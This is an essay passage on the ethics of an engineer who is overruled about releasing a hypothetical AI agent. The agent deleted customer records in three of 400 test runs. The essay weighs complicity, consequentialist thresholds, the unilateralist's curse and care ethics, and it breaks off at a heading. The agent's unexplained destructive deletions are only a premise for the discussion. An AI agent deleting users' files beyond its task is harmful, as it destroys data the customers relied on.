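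The warning also changes the manager's position. After reading the report, the manager can no longer plead ignorance of the deletions and has to defend the judgment that the tests were unrealistic. Ignorance is not always an excuse anyway. The philosopher Holly Smith used the term "benighting act" for an earlier choice that leaves someone culpably ignorant later. A manager who refused to replay real customers' jobs on copies of their files, for fear of the result, would be to blame for not knowing it.

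*On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) points out that when several people commit a wrong together, each of them bears full responsibility for the outcome. Responsibility is not a fixed quantity that people divide, so a warning adds to the manager's responsibility without taking the same amount away from the engineer.

Responsibility for what to do next has looser conditions. The engineer needs only enough knowledge to suspect a danger and enough control to take some step that would help. After losing the argument about the date, the engineer can still ask the company to log every deletion, warn the support staff what to look for, and find out which customers have no backups. Few other people understand the danger as well, so this kind of responsibility may grow after the decision, even though blame for the release falls mainly on the manager.

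Responsibility also changes as evidence arrives. If customers ran the agent 10,000 times in its first week and it deleted nothing, the manager would almost certainly have been right about the tests. Even at the lowest failure rate consistent with the test results, the chance of a week without deletions would be less than one in a million. If 50 customers lost files, the manager's objection would have been wrong, and both the manager and the engineer would have to act on what they had learned since the release. An engineer who was blameless at release could become blameworthy a week later by ignoring the logs.

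### The problem of many hands

In a 1980 article about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. He proposed judging officials one at a time, by what each contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it. He rejected two simpler answers. Under the hierarchical answer, responsibility falls on whoever is highest in the chain of command, which is the view an engineer adopts by saying "the manager decided". But superiors often cannot know or control what happens below them, and subordinates who see a wrong and help with it anyway have made their own choice. Under the collective answer, everyone in the organisation is responsible, which leaves no way to distinguish the person who planned a wrong from the person who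 typed the minutes.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in the 1990s. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its programmers had made errors, its designers had relied on software for protections that earlier machines had built into the hardware, and hospital staff had grown used to error messages they didn't understand. Nissenbaum observed that the people closest to a failure often didn't make the decisions that led to it. She named three further obstacles to holding anyone accountable: developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it. In the release case, the manager could say that every agent makes mistakes, the support staff could blame the agent, and the customer's contract probably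 limits what the company has to pay.

The Ford Pinto case shows how people can avoid responsibility without intending to. According to the textbook chapter *Confidentiality and its limits*, Ford's engineers discovered the danger to the fuel tank and offered executives several fixes, the most expensive costing about $10 a car. Accountants compared the cost of a safer design with the likely cost of settling lawsuits, and executives approved the car unchanged. Legal scholars have since disputed how far that calculation guided the decision. But on the chapter's account, the engineers could say they had reported the flaw, the accountants that they had only done the calculations, and the executives that they had relied on expert analysis. The engineers had also calculated that the unmodified Pinto was no less safe than rival small cars, which made the executives' choice easier to defend.

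In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which nobody is responsible because nobody could predict or control what the machine would do. The release case has no such gap. The engineer, the manager and anyone else who read the report knew that the agent had deleted records three times in 400 runs, and that is enough for blame even though nobody can explain why the agent does it. If anything, too many people are responsible, which may help customers no more than a gap would if those people all blame each other.

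Some contributors have a good excuse. The researcher who improved the underlying model two years earlier helped to make the agent possible, but may never have heard of this product. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, gives the similar example of a researcher who develops a better facial recognition algorithm. She contributes to whatever harm people later do with it, but may not be blameworthy. Her excuse weakens once she learns how a particular customer uses the algorithm, if she can still do something about it. The release engineer tested this agent for this release, so cannot use this excuse.

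### When a whole group stops seeing the danger

The knowledge condition is harder to apply if the people in charge sincerely believed they were acting safely. Diane Vaughan argues in her 1996 book on Challenger that NASA's managers did believe this. She concluded that they had mostly followed the rules and had come to accept a growing danger by doing so, although she had expected to find that they knowingly broke rules to keep to the schedule.

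Vaughan found the same sequence repeated over several years. Engineers discovered unexpected O-ring damage and formally acknowledged that the risk was higher than they had thought. They then reviewed the evidence and found reasons to believe that the joint would still hold. NASA and Thiokol recorded the risk as acceptable, and the shuttle flew. When it came back safely, they treated the flight as evidence that the risk was acceptable, and the next review began from a more permissive standard. Each step looked small to the people who took it. They had few chances to see the whole pattern, since damage appeared on some flights but not others and the information was scattered across different offices.

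*NASA Virtue Ethics* (2020) sees the flights that followed Boisjoly's 1985 warning as a sign that management practice at NASA and Thiokol had changed the framework in which people made decisions. Seventeen years after Challenger, some NASA engineers feared that a piece of insulation had made a hole in the wing of the shuttle Columbia. According to SmartBrief, managers replied that insulation had come off in earlier launches without doing harm. Columbia broke apart on its return, killing its crew of seven.

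Vaughan's account explains the managers' state of mind better than it excuses them. A person who has drifted into a false belief may still be to blame for one of the steps that led there. Mulloy's repeated waivers of his own launch constraint are obvious candidates, and the Rogers Commission thought commercial pressure on Thiokol mattered a good deal on the night before the launch. Vaughan's account also implicates the engineers, because they wrote many of the analyses that found the earlier damage acceptable. Likewise, if an AI company's testing team had approved the previous version of the agent after one unexplained deletion, it would have helped set the standard that the manager now applies to three deletions.

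### Davis's three paradoxes

De George's conditions treat the engineer rather like a passer-by who happens to have useful information. Michael Davis thought this was where the standard theory went wrong. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he described three conflicts between the theory and what we know about actual whistleblowers.

The paradox of burden is that many whistleblowers believe they had to speak, although the general duty to help would hardly ever require anyone to blow the whistle. Most people accept that a stranger must prevent harm when doing so takes little sacrifice, for example by wading into a shallow pond to save a child, but whistleblowing rarely takes so little. Davis's explanation was that whistleblowers, unlike strangers, are "generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal" (quoted in Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing*).

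The paradox of missing harm is that some whistleblowers reveal wrongs that harm nobody in the ordinary sense, such as falsifying an official record. A defender of the standard theory could call this a harm to the public, but Davis objected that "harm" would then mean little more than "moral wrong".

The paradox of failure is that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they warn about. If preventing harm were what justified whistleblowing, most whistleblowers would have had no justification, which would be odd.

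### The complicity theory

Davis proposed that the obligation comes from the whistleblower's own part in the wrong. Kenyon, in *Repercussions and responsibility*, paraphrases the six conditions from a later version of the theory. An engineer must blow the whistle when all of these hold:

1. The engineer knows about the wrong through involvement in the organisation.
2. The engineer is a voluntary member of it.
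3. The engineer believes that what the organisation is doing is morally wrong.
4. The engineer believes that their own involvement contributes to the wrong, and that it will probably continue unless they report it.
5. The engineer is justified in both of those beliefs.
6. Both beliefs are true.

The conditions do not mention harm, whether the burden is reasonable, or the engineer's chance of preventing anything. Jing draws the contrast in *Speaking Truth to Power*, where a complicity-based argument treats taking part in a wrong as itself wrong, whatever the consequences.

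The release engineer learned of the deletions by testing the agent and works for the company by choice, so the conditions on involvement and membership are met. The other conditions depend on what the company does next. If it goes ahead after an honest disagreement about risk, it might not be doing anything wrong. But if it tells customers that the agent passed 400 tests and leaves out the three deletions, it would be deceiving them even if no customer ever lost a file, and the engineer's own tests would be part of the deception. Davis's theory handles this case better than De George's, which can't be applied until the harm is estimated.

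The requirement that the engineer's beliefs be true is harder to accept. Suppose the marketing department did plan to publish the deletions, but the engineer had good reason to think otherwise. Under Davis's conditions, the engineer would have had no obligation to go public, but could not have known that at the time. We could hardly criticise them for going public on a justified belief, even though they would have been mistaken about their duty.

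Davis tested the theory on Boisjoly's testimony to the Rogers Commission in February 1986, weeks after the crew had died, when nothing he said could save them. In Davis's view, the wrong at that stage was falsifying the commission's record. Boisjoly knew what had happened on the call because he had taken part in it, and he worked for Thiokol voluntarily. If others had given an account that left out the engineers' opposition, his silence as the company's expert on seals would have helped mislead the commission. On this reading, he had to testify because he would otherwise have joined in a deception, and the paradoxes of missing harm and failure do not arise.

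### Kline's defence of the older theory

Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, replied that the paradoxes rest on misunderstandings of the older theory or misreadings of its standard cases, including Challenger and the Pinto. De George's wording partly supports this. He makes the obligation to disclose depend on whether the engineer has good reason to expect success, so a disclosure that fails can still have been obligatory. A merely permissible disclosure needs no prospect of success. His conditions for permission are sufficient but not necessary, so disclosing harmless fraud could also be justified. Challenger is also a doubtful example of a case with no harm left to prevent, because NASA intended to fly the shuttle again and a false record could have left the next crew with the same joint.

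The paradox of burden holds up better. One version of De George's account does consider the burden on engineers, since it requires them to go public only if they can expect to succeed without unreasonable personal sacrifice. But an engineer who faces dismissal may then have no duty to go public, and Davis's complaint was that such engineers often do have one. Someone who knows that their own work is about to injure people seems to have a stronger duty to act than someone who reads about the danger in a newspaper.

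Kline's main objection is that Davis cannot explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers, even though a disclosure may damage a company's reputation, lose its shareholders money and put its staff out of work. If the aim were only to keep the whistleblower from being complicit, the public would have little reason to accept these losses. This is a good point about what whistleblowing is for, but it doesn't refute Davis's account of who must do it. Lawmakers may protect engineers because disclosures prevent harm, while a particular engineer has to speak because of what they helped to build.

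### Engineers who did none of the work

Davis's theory has an awkward consequence for people who took no part in the release. Suppose an engineer in the company's billing department comes across the test report in a shared folder. They know as much as the tester and could warn customers just as well, but they have no obligation under the complicity theory because nothing they did contributed to the release. Kenyon's paraphrase, which requires only that involvement contribute "to some degree", might make them complicit because billing keeps the company running, but it would then make the cleaner complicit too.

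Davis's account also exempts people who leave. It requires an employee to speak out if their work would otherwise contribute to the wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* notes that this limits whistleblowers to current insiders. Many readers find it strange to exclude Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and Edward Snowden. The result is even stranger for an overruled engineer, who could end the obligation by resigning silently the day before the release, without making customers any safer.

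*Confidentiality and its limits* makes the duty to go public depend on professional status instead. Professionals whose work contributes to harm must object internally and then go public if that fails, while people without professional duties may go public but need not. The chapter's example is Ronald Haeberle, the army photographer who recorded the massacre of more than 500 villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968 and kept his photographs from the press until November 1969. The author finds strong reason to say that Haeberle had no duty to release them, because his rank did not make him a professional. Many people will find that hard to accept, given what he had seen and what his pictures could prove. Applied to AI, the same reasoning would excuse most developers from the duty to go public because they hold no licence.

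Complicity is only one of several sources of obligation. The billing engineer still has the ordinary duty to prevent serious harm when doing so takes little effort or risk, as it does to ask the safety team whether anyone has told the customers. The tester has that duty too, and also a stronger one not to let their own work mislead people, so it is fair to ask the tester to risk more.

### Grading four people in the release case

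Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity allows for degrees. They define it as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. If the release is a reasonable decision, nobody is complicit in anything, so suppose again that the company advertises the 400 tests and hides the deletions. In their book, as *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets it out, an accomplice's blame follows this formula:

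blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness is how seriously wrong the main act was. Responsibility depends on how voluntarily the accomplice acted, and on whether they knew that they were contributing and that the act was wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint bears no responsibility in this sense and so is not to blame. Contribution depends on factors such as how central the accomplice's part was, how close it was to the harm, and whether anyone could reverse it. Shared purpose is how far the accomplice's aims matched the wrongdoer's.

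The table gives each factor a value between 0 and 1, with badness set at 0.5 for everyone. The values are invented, and only the reasons for them matter. The silent colleague is another tester, who agreed with the report but said nothing when the manager asked the team for objections.

| Person | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester who objected | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.045 |
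| Colleague who kept silent | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Engineer who ships the code | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Manager | Principal | Principal | Principal | Outside the formula |

The tester scores highest on responsibility because the report proves that they knew. Objecting reduces their blame by showing that they did not share the manager's purpose, and it keeps their contribution small as long as they stay out of the launch. It does not lower their responsibility score or excuse what they do next. If the tester went on to write the safety statement for customers, their contribution might rise to 0.7 and their blame to about 0.3, which is more than that of the engineer who ships the code.

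The colleague's complicity score depends on which view of silence is right. Lepora and Goodin think that deliberately overlooking a wrong can fall short of complicity if it doesn't affect what happens. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* defends a stricter view, on which people have obligations to deliberate with one another. On this view, someone who knows that a colleague is sexually harassing students has to report it, and is complicit if they don't. In the release case, the two views lead to similar conclusions because the manager asked for the colleague's opinion. A second objection might have changed the decision, and the manager could take silence for agreement, as NASA did at the end of the Thiokol call. On Lepora and Goodin's view, it would be harder to blame a colleague whom nobody had consulted.

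The engineer who ships the code is closest to the harm, but might argue that someone else would have shipped it. Katz, who writes about consumers buying from companies that do wrong, argues that a person can contribute causally to an outcome even when so many others contribute that it would have happened anyway. On that view, the engineer can still contribute to the harm even if a replacement would have shipped the same code. Fear of dismissal reduces the engineer's responsibility somewhat, but less than a threat to their life would. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* classes an engineer who helps build an oppressive system under threat of dismissal as a complicit collaborator.

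If the shipping engineer also wants the release to go ahead as planned, with a shared purpose of 0.3, their blame rises from 0.28 to 0.49. Shared purpose adds the same 0.21 whether the engineer helps with a trivial fib or a fatal deception, which is a flaw in the formula. Multiplying shared purpose by badness would fix this. The review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* calls the framework "a bit clunky" but useful to people working through a real predicament.

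Writers on complicity also disagree about whether contributing to a wrong is always blameworthy. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, says it is, while Lepora and Goodin say it may be the best available choice. Their book begins with a young soldier in a war-torn country asking Lepora, a doctor, whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, then wondered whether her answer made her complicit. The shipping engineer could face a much milder version of this choice when deciding whether to help release the agent on the condition that it keeps a copy of every deleted file for 30 days. If refusing would mean a release without the copies, it is hard to see why helping would be wrong. The engineer would still have to justify helping, because customers would be relying on a false account of the tests.

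The manager is a principal rather than an accomplice, because the others contribute to the wrong the manager commits by deciding to release the agent and hide the deletions. An executive who had insisted on the date and approved the advertising would be a co-principal and equally responsible. The manager's best defence is an honest belief that the three deletions came from faulty tests and were not evidence of how the product would behave for customers. That defence is easier to make if the report was vague, so a tester who wants the manager to answer for the decision should describe each deletion and explain why it could happen to a real customer.

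## Weighing the consequences of speaking out, staying and leaving

Unlike complicity theories, which judge engineers by their part in a wrong, consequentialism judges an act by its results. On this view, the tester and the billing engineer who found the report in a shared folder both face the question of whether speaking out would do more good than harm. Neither can answer with much confidence, but simple arithmetic shows which facts the answer depends on.

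### When a doubtful warning is worth giving

Five quantities matter.

- p is the chance that the warning is right.
- d is how much speaking adds to the chance that the company stops the release.
- h is the harm averted if the company stops a release that really is dangerous.
- f is the cost of a needless delay.
- c is the cost of speaking to the engineer and others, which they pay whether or not it works.

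Speaking averts harm only if the warning is right and the company changes its mind because of it, so the expected benefit is p·d·h. If the warning is wrong and the company stops anyway, the delay achieves nothing, and the expected cost of that is (1−p)·d·f. The engineer should therefore speak if

p·d·h > (1−p)·d·f + c

which is the same as requiring p to be greater than (f + c/d) / (h + f).

In the release case, count the harm to one customer who permanently loses its records as one unit. At the earlier upper estimate of 22 such customers a week, the total would reach about 100 in under five weeks, so take h = 100. Suppose a needless delay is as bad as ten such losses (f = 10), speaking out is as bad as three (c = 3), and speaking out raises the chance of stopping the release by 30 percentage points (d = 0.3). The threshold is then 20/110, or about 18%. An engineer who sees only a 20% chance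 that the manager is wrong about the tests should still speak out, because a missed danger does ten times as much harm as a needless delay.

The table shows how the threshold moves with the cost of speaking and its chance of working.

| Cost of speaking (c) | Threshold for p if d = 0.3 | Threshold for p if d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (0) | 9% | 9% |
| A memo to an executive (0.5) | 11% | 14% |
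| The starting example (3) | 18% | 36% |
| Severe retaliation (15) | 55% | No level is high enough |

Internal dissent with little downside is worthwhile even for a rather doubtful warning. If speaking has no downside, d drops out of the formula, so "they won't listen" is a reason for silence only when speaking has one. Retaliation makes the downside large. It doesn't affect whether the agent deletes files, but in the first column it makes silence the better choice for every warning with an 18% to 55% chance of being right. A company that punishes dissent loses those warnings, including many it would have wanted to hear.

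The formula compares speaking with silence, but an engineer usually has several ways to speak. Suppose the warning has an even chance of being right. A letter to an executive with d = 0.2 and c = 0.5 has an expected net benefit of 10 − 1 − 0.5, or 8.5 units. For going to a newspaper, with d = 0.3 and c = 12, the expected net benefit is 15 − 1.5 − 12, or 1.5 units. Both are better than silence, but the letter is much better and should come first. If the executive refuses, the engineer can compare the newspaper with silence again, after lowering p if the executive gave a good reason. This is roughly De George's order of steps, but here the order follows from the letter's much lower c, so it would change if the executive were likely to respond to the letter by deleting the test logs.

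### The unilateralist's curse

The calculation so far leaves out everyone else who has read the test report. Suppose that disclosing it to the press would be a mistake, and that each of 20 insiders, judging independently, has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding otherwise. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one goes to the press is about 64%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises even if every insider is careful and cares only about the common good, because the person with the most favourable view of disclosure decides for all of them.

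Bostrom and colleagues based the unilateralist's curse on the winner's curse in auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person's estimate of an action's value is its true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, one person would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four people would do so is about 50%. Their clearest historical example is Thomas Austin, who released a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other settlers could have done so but had not, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

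They propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less ready to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways of doing this.

The simplest option is to share evidence and reasons. Two testers who compare notes may find that one of them misread a log. This won't always produce agreement, and in some cases the dispute is about whether to share the information at all.

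A second way is for each person to correct their own estimate. An engineer's decision to disclose makes a difference only if everybody else has held back, so the engineer should ask how good disclosure looks if all the others judged it unwise. In the paper's example, where the true values of actions and the errors in people's estimates are equally spread out, a person acting alone should go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations when two people could each act, and to 1 when four could. Few people can do this calculation for a real decision, as the paper acknowledges.

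The third way is to keep your own opinion but let the group decide what to do. Letting an arbitrarily chosen member decide would remove the bias, but nobody would accept it. More practical rules are to follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or act on how you think such a vote would go. Voting works well when errors are independent. If five testers each have a 10% chance of being wrong, a majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause work on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety at the Asilomar conference the following February.

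The 64% figure probably overstates the danger inside a company. The 20 insiders have read the same report and talked to one another, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If they always erred together, the chance of a wrongful disclosure would stay at 5%. Fear of dismissal also holds people back. Bostrom and colleagues accept that where other pressures already discourage people from acting alone, the unilateralist's curse may bring the number of such acts closer to the right level.

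Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history seems to count against their advice to defer to an imagined vote, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this as a reason to reject it. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that the imagined vote could include outsiders. The second reply is a large concession, because the result then depends on who has a vote. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers would probably have voted against launching, but the managers approved it. In the release case, customers have more at stake than anybody in the company, and an engineer can reasonably include them in the imagined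 vote. The curse is also a much weaker objection to internal dissent than to going to the press, since an executive who receives a mistaken memo can set it aside.

### Rival companies and the same arithmetic

A company can also release an AI agent on its own, whatever others think. Suppose five rival companies each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous agent. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Whether such an agent gets released depends on the most optimistic company, just as whether a secret gets out depends on the most confident insider. An engineer whose manager warns against acting alone could fairly reply that the company would also be acting alone by releasing the agent.

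If the engineer persuades one of the five companies never to make this mistake, the chance that at least one company makes it falls only from 41% to 34%. When the harm is deleted files, a company that holds back its agent still protects its own customers, unless they switch to a rival's. But if a single release by any company could cause a catastrophe, one company's restraint removes only a small part of the risk. A regulator with power over all five could reduce the risk much more, so an engineer with evidence of a shared danger has a reason to take it to a regulator as well as trying to delay one product.

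AI companies draw a different conclusion, according to Fortune (2026). They reason that no rival will act as responsibly, so the responsible company has the best chance of making powerful AI safe if it builds it first. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* calls this a trap in which nobody believes they can stop alone, because that would put whoever is least worried in the lead. The reasoning could be correct for at most one of the five companies, since only one can be the most responsible, and each has a strong motive to believe that it is that company.

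### If you don't do it, someone else will

Individual engineers use a similar argument, called the replaceability argument, about their own jobs. If the engineer in the release case resigns or refuses to help, the company will find somebody else, perhaps somebody less careful, and the engineer will have achieved nothing or made things worse.

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, considers it a weak argument that somebody else would do the job anyway. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, a less able replacement would do less harm. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that AI companies are short of skilled people, in which case one more person adds to the work that gets done. The guide also holds that people who think a job harmful have a strong common-sense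 reason not to do it, even if somebody else will.

The prospect of being replaced by someone less skilled gives a safety tester a better reason to stay than it gives an engineer who ships code. A worse tester may miss the next dangerous fault, whereas a slower engineer may delay the release by a week.

Chiodo (2026), in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, teaches students at Cambridge to replace "someone else will" with "someone else might". Few people have advanced mathematical training, and a new team may struggle to take over complicated work if nobody from the old team will explain it. Even when the company finds a replacement, the delay can last until the opportunity for harm has passed or the managers have changed. In the formula, refusing has d = 0.3 if the company has a 70% chance of finding a replacement in time, and d = 0.01 if the chance is 99%. At Thiokol, McDonald's refusal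 caused no delay because signing a form took no rare skill. By contrast, a newcomer might need weeks to rebuild the part of an agent that handles customers' files.

Other people argue that one more person makes little difference in such a large field. An expert consulted for 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* estimated that a leading machine learning conference had about 6,000 authors in 2021. One more person would add a six-thousandth to the field's progress, and what that person learned might do much more for safety. But a small share of a large harm can still be large. If the field's work did 60,000 units of harm, the average share would be 10 units, as much as all the harm from a needless delay in the release case. 80,000 Hours doesn't think the argument is always wrong, but is wary of it because people can use it to excuse unethical work.

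### What staying and leaving can achieve

An engineer who stays can still influence later decisions. Safety researchers inside an AI company have access to stronger models and more computing power than outsiders do, and staff who write safety procedures can talk to the people who must follow them. *Ten people on the inside* argues that even at a company that cares little about the risk of its AI systems pursuing their own aims, ten thoughtful employees with a minimal budget could reduce that risk substantially. This seems plausible for measures that nobody else has to think about, such as logging what an agent does, but less plausible for measures that slow other teams down, as most useful precautions do.

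Staying also keeps the engineer informed, which matters if a worse danger appears later. An engineer who blows the whistle will probably not see later results, and so may save that one chance until the evidence is clearer. But companies may share the most important results only with senior staff, and danger often grows without any single moment that outsiders would recognise as decisive, so an engineer who waits for one may wait too long.

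Leaving withholds the engineer's skill and can send a signal that is hard to fake. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his equity would have vested, he told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. Colleagues, however, may be more impressed by someone who still owns shares and argues for a delay that would reduce their value. A person who resigns also can't count on being heard. Lichtenberg (2026) implies this in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* by asking why Coxon's warning spread when so many others had not.

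People can usually speak more freely after leaving a company, but some speak out while still employed and others remain restricted after they leave. The Next Web notes that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems act as intended, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and stayed. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

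Suppose the company in the release case will release ten more agents over two years, and two of them will be dangerous, with h = 100 each. If the tester would stop a dangerous release 10% of the time and a replacement would do so 4% of the time, staying averts 2 × 0.06 × 100, or 12 units of harm. Suppose also that a public resignation would add 10 percentage points to the chance of stopping the present release, and that the warning has a 40% chance of being right. Resigning is then worth 4 − 0.6, or 3.4 units, before counting the loss of salary, so the tester should stay. But colleagues may stop inviting an overruled tester to meetings. If the tester's chance of stopping a dangerous release falls to 5%, staying averts only 2 units, and resigning becomes the better choice on this count. The tester should therefore watch whether their reports still lead anyone to change a product.

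### Guesses and self-interest

All of these numbers are guesses, and an engineer could choose them to justify almost anything. The usual consequentialist reply is that people who refuse to estimate still have to decide, and so rely on estimates they haven't examined. A better reply is that the engineer can try a range of values and see whether the answer changes. With d = 0.3, f = 10 and c = 3, the threshold is 33% if h is 50 and about 10% if h is 200. An engineer who thinks the warning has a 50% chance of being right should speak out in either case, and needn't settle how bad the deletions would be. But if h is 50 and d is only 0.1, the threshold rises to 67% and the answer changes. This engineer would do better to find out who can stop the release than to refine the estimate of harm.

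Self-interest is a more serious difficulty because it biases the estimates themselves. If worry about a mortgage lowers an engineer's estimate of p from an honest 25% to 15%, it falls below the 18% threshold, and the engineer stays silent with a clear conscience. 80,000 Hours warns of "golden handcuffs", high pay tied to length of service that keeps people in a job longer than they think they should stay. It adds that colleagues can change a person's view of the risks through social pressure as well as good arguments. Resentment of the manager or a wish for public attention can bias the estimates in the other direction. Engineers can reduce these biases by writing down p, d and h before working out what they would lose by speaking out, and by asking somebody outside the company who owns no shares in it to check the estimates.

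### George the chemist

Even accurate numbers might leave out something important. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to a man who has no scruples and will pursue the research more zealously.

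George seems to have every consequentialist reason to accept the job, since his family would have an income and the weapons research would go more slowly. Venkatesh's *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons* defines utilitarianism, the most familiar form of consequentialism, as the view that morally one ought to choose the option that will produce the most overall well-being. Williams thought that utilitarians would find the answer obvious, and that they would be wrong. On their view, if George refuses, he is as responsible for what the other man then does as for his own actions. Williams believed that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons, and Williams wrote that asking him to drop that commitment because another man's plans have changed which option produces the most well-being is an attack on his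 integrity.

One reply is that George's refusal is squeamish, since he avoids doing the work himself while the other man builds more weapons. Williams answered that this treats George's conviction as an unpleasant feeling, when it is a judgement that the work is wrong. Utilitarians can also count the damage the job would do to George's character. Williams doubted that such effects would often change the result, and counting them still treats the conviction as one item in a sum. Venkatesh's thesis defends utilitarianism against this and two other objections from Williams.

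Williams did not think integrity always outweighs consequences. In his other example, soldiers will shoot twenty prisoners unless a traveller called Jim shoots one, which would save the other nineteen. The prisoners are in front of him, begging him to accept. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, though not obviously so.

An overruled engineer can be in George's position or Jim's. An engineer asked to write a safety statement that hides the deletions is close to George's position, even if a replacement would write a slightly more misleading one, because the engineer would be telling the lie. A tester who stays to run honest tests on the next agent doesn't give up a commitment to honesty, even if the company is behaving badly. The customers would probably want that tester to stay, which makes the case more like Jim's. Integrity is therefore a strong reason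 to refuse particular tasks but a weaker reason to resign.

### Rules adopted in advance

Consequentialists can also address self-interest, and some of Williams's worry, by having engineers decide beforehand what they will do and keep to it, instead of weighing each case as it comes. A rule consequentialist holds that an act is right if it follows the set of rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that their norms against acting alone could belong to such a set, and a norm against writing false safety statements is at least as good a candidate.

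Testers can agree before running an agent on exactly which results would lead them to speak out. Suppose they decide to write to an executive if the agent deletes records three or more times in 400 runs. If the true deletion rate is 1%, they will write about 76% of the time. If it is only 0.1%, they will raise a false alarm less than 1% of the time. Writing after a single deletion would catch the 1% agent 98% of the time, but would raise a false alarm about the 0.1% agent 33% of the time. Since a memo takes little effort, a team might reasonably send one after a single deletion but ask the company to delay only after three.

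Chiodo advises agreeing on limits with colleagues before any dispute starts, and saving enough money to be able to leave. One suggested agreement is that if any member of a team objects to a piece of work, the whole team will refuse to do it. This makes the objector much harder to replace, but it also gives everyone a veto, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse applies to vetoes too. If five engineers each have a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good project, the team will block it 41% of the time. Requiring a majority would avoid most of these mistakes, but a lone engineer who was right would then have no support.

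The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, whom Williams was answering, thought it irrational to follow a rule after seeing that breaking it would do more good. That is sensible when a rule exists only to save time. This rule exists to guard against judgement that salary and friendship may have biased, and the same bias may make this release seem like an exception. An engineer who believes it is one should put the case to someone who will gain nothing from the release, before the deadline makes it convenient to agree.

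## What an ethics of care asks of the engineer

Philosophers who defend an ethics of care start with particular people, and look at what they need and who can provide it. They think moral duties grow out of these relationships, and that someone who applies a principle without knowing the people involved can easily miss what matters. By contrast, an engineer who calculates whether to speak out counts each customer as a unit of harm, and one who consults a professional code treats customers as members of the public.

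### From Gilligan to Tronto

The psychologist Carol Gilligan developed the ethics of care in the early 1980s in response to her mentor, Lawrence Kohlberg. Kohlberg ranked people's moral development by how far they reasoned from universal principles, and girls tended to score lower than boys. Gilligan thought his scale overlooked a different and equally good way of reasoning. Her best-known example, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, compares how two children, Jake and Amy, answered one of Kohlberg's test questions: should a man called Heinz steal an overpriced drug he cannot afford to save his wife's life? Jake treats this rather like a maths problem and says Heinz should, because the right to life outranks the right to property. Amy says he shouldn't, since he might go to prison and leave his wife in a new predicament. She expects the druggist to help once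 somebody explains the situation.

In the release case, Jake would probably ask whether customers' interest in their records outranks the manager's right to decide. Amy would want to know whether the manager had ever talked to a customer who had no backups. This contrast doesn't depend on sex, and Gilligan described it as one of theme rather than gender. Critics objected that she had studied too narrow a group, and wider samples gave more mixed results.

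The philosopher Nel Noddings developed a fuller theory of care in *Caring* (1984), using a mother's care for her child as the model. The person who cares tries to receive the other's needs as the other feels them, without projecting their own. Noddings distinguished "caring for" someone, which means attending to them directly, from "caring about" them, which may involve only good intentions. She thought nobody could care for everyone, and that we owe less to distant people when we have no hope of completing the care. This conclusion is awkward for an engineer whose product goes to strangers. Noddings later accepted a stronger obligation to distant people, though she still held that we cannot care for all of them.

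Joan Tronto, a political theorist, moved care further from the family. With Berenice Fisher, she defined it as everything we do to maintain and repair our world so that we can live in it as well as possible. Critics complain that this covers nearly every human activity, but its breadth lets it include software testing, which the model of a mother and child does not. Tronto divided care into four elements: attentiveness (noticing a need), responsibility (being willing to meet it), competence (meeting it well) and responsiveness (finding out how the person receiving care sees things, and watching for abuse of their weaker position).

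### The four elements in the release case

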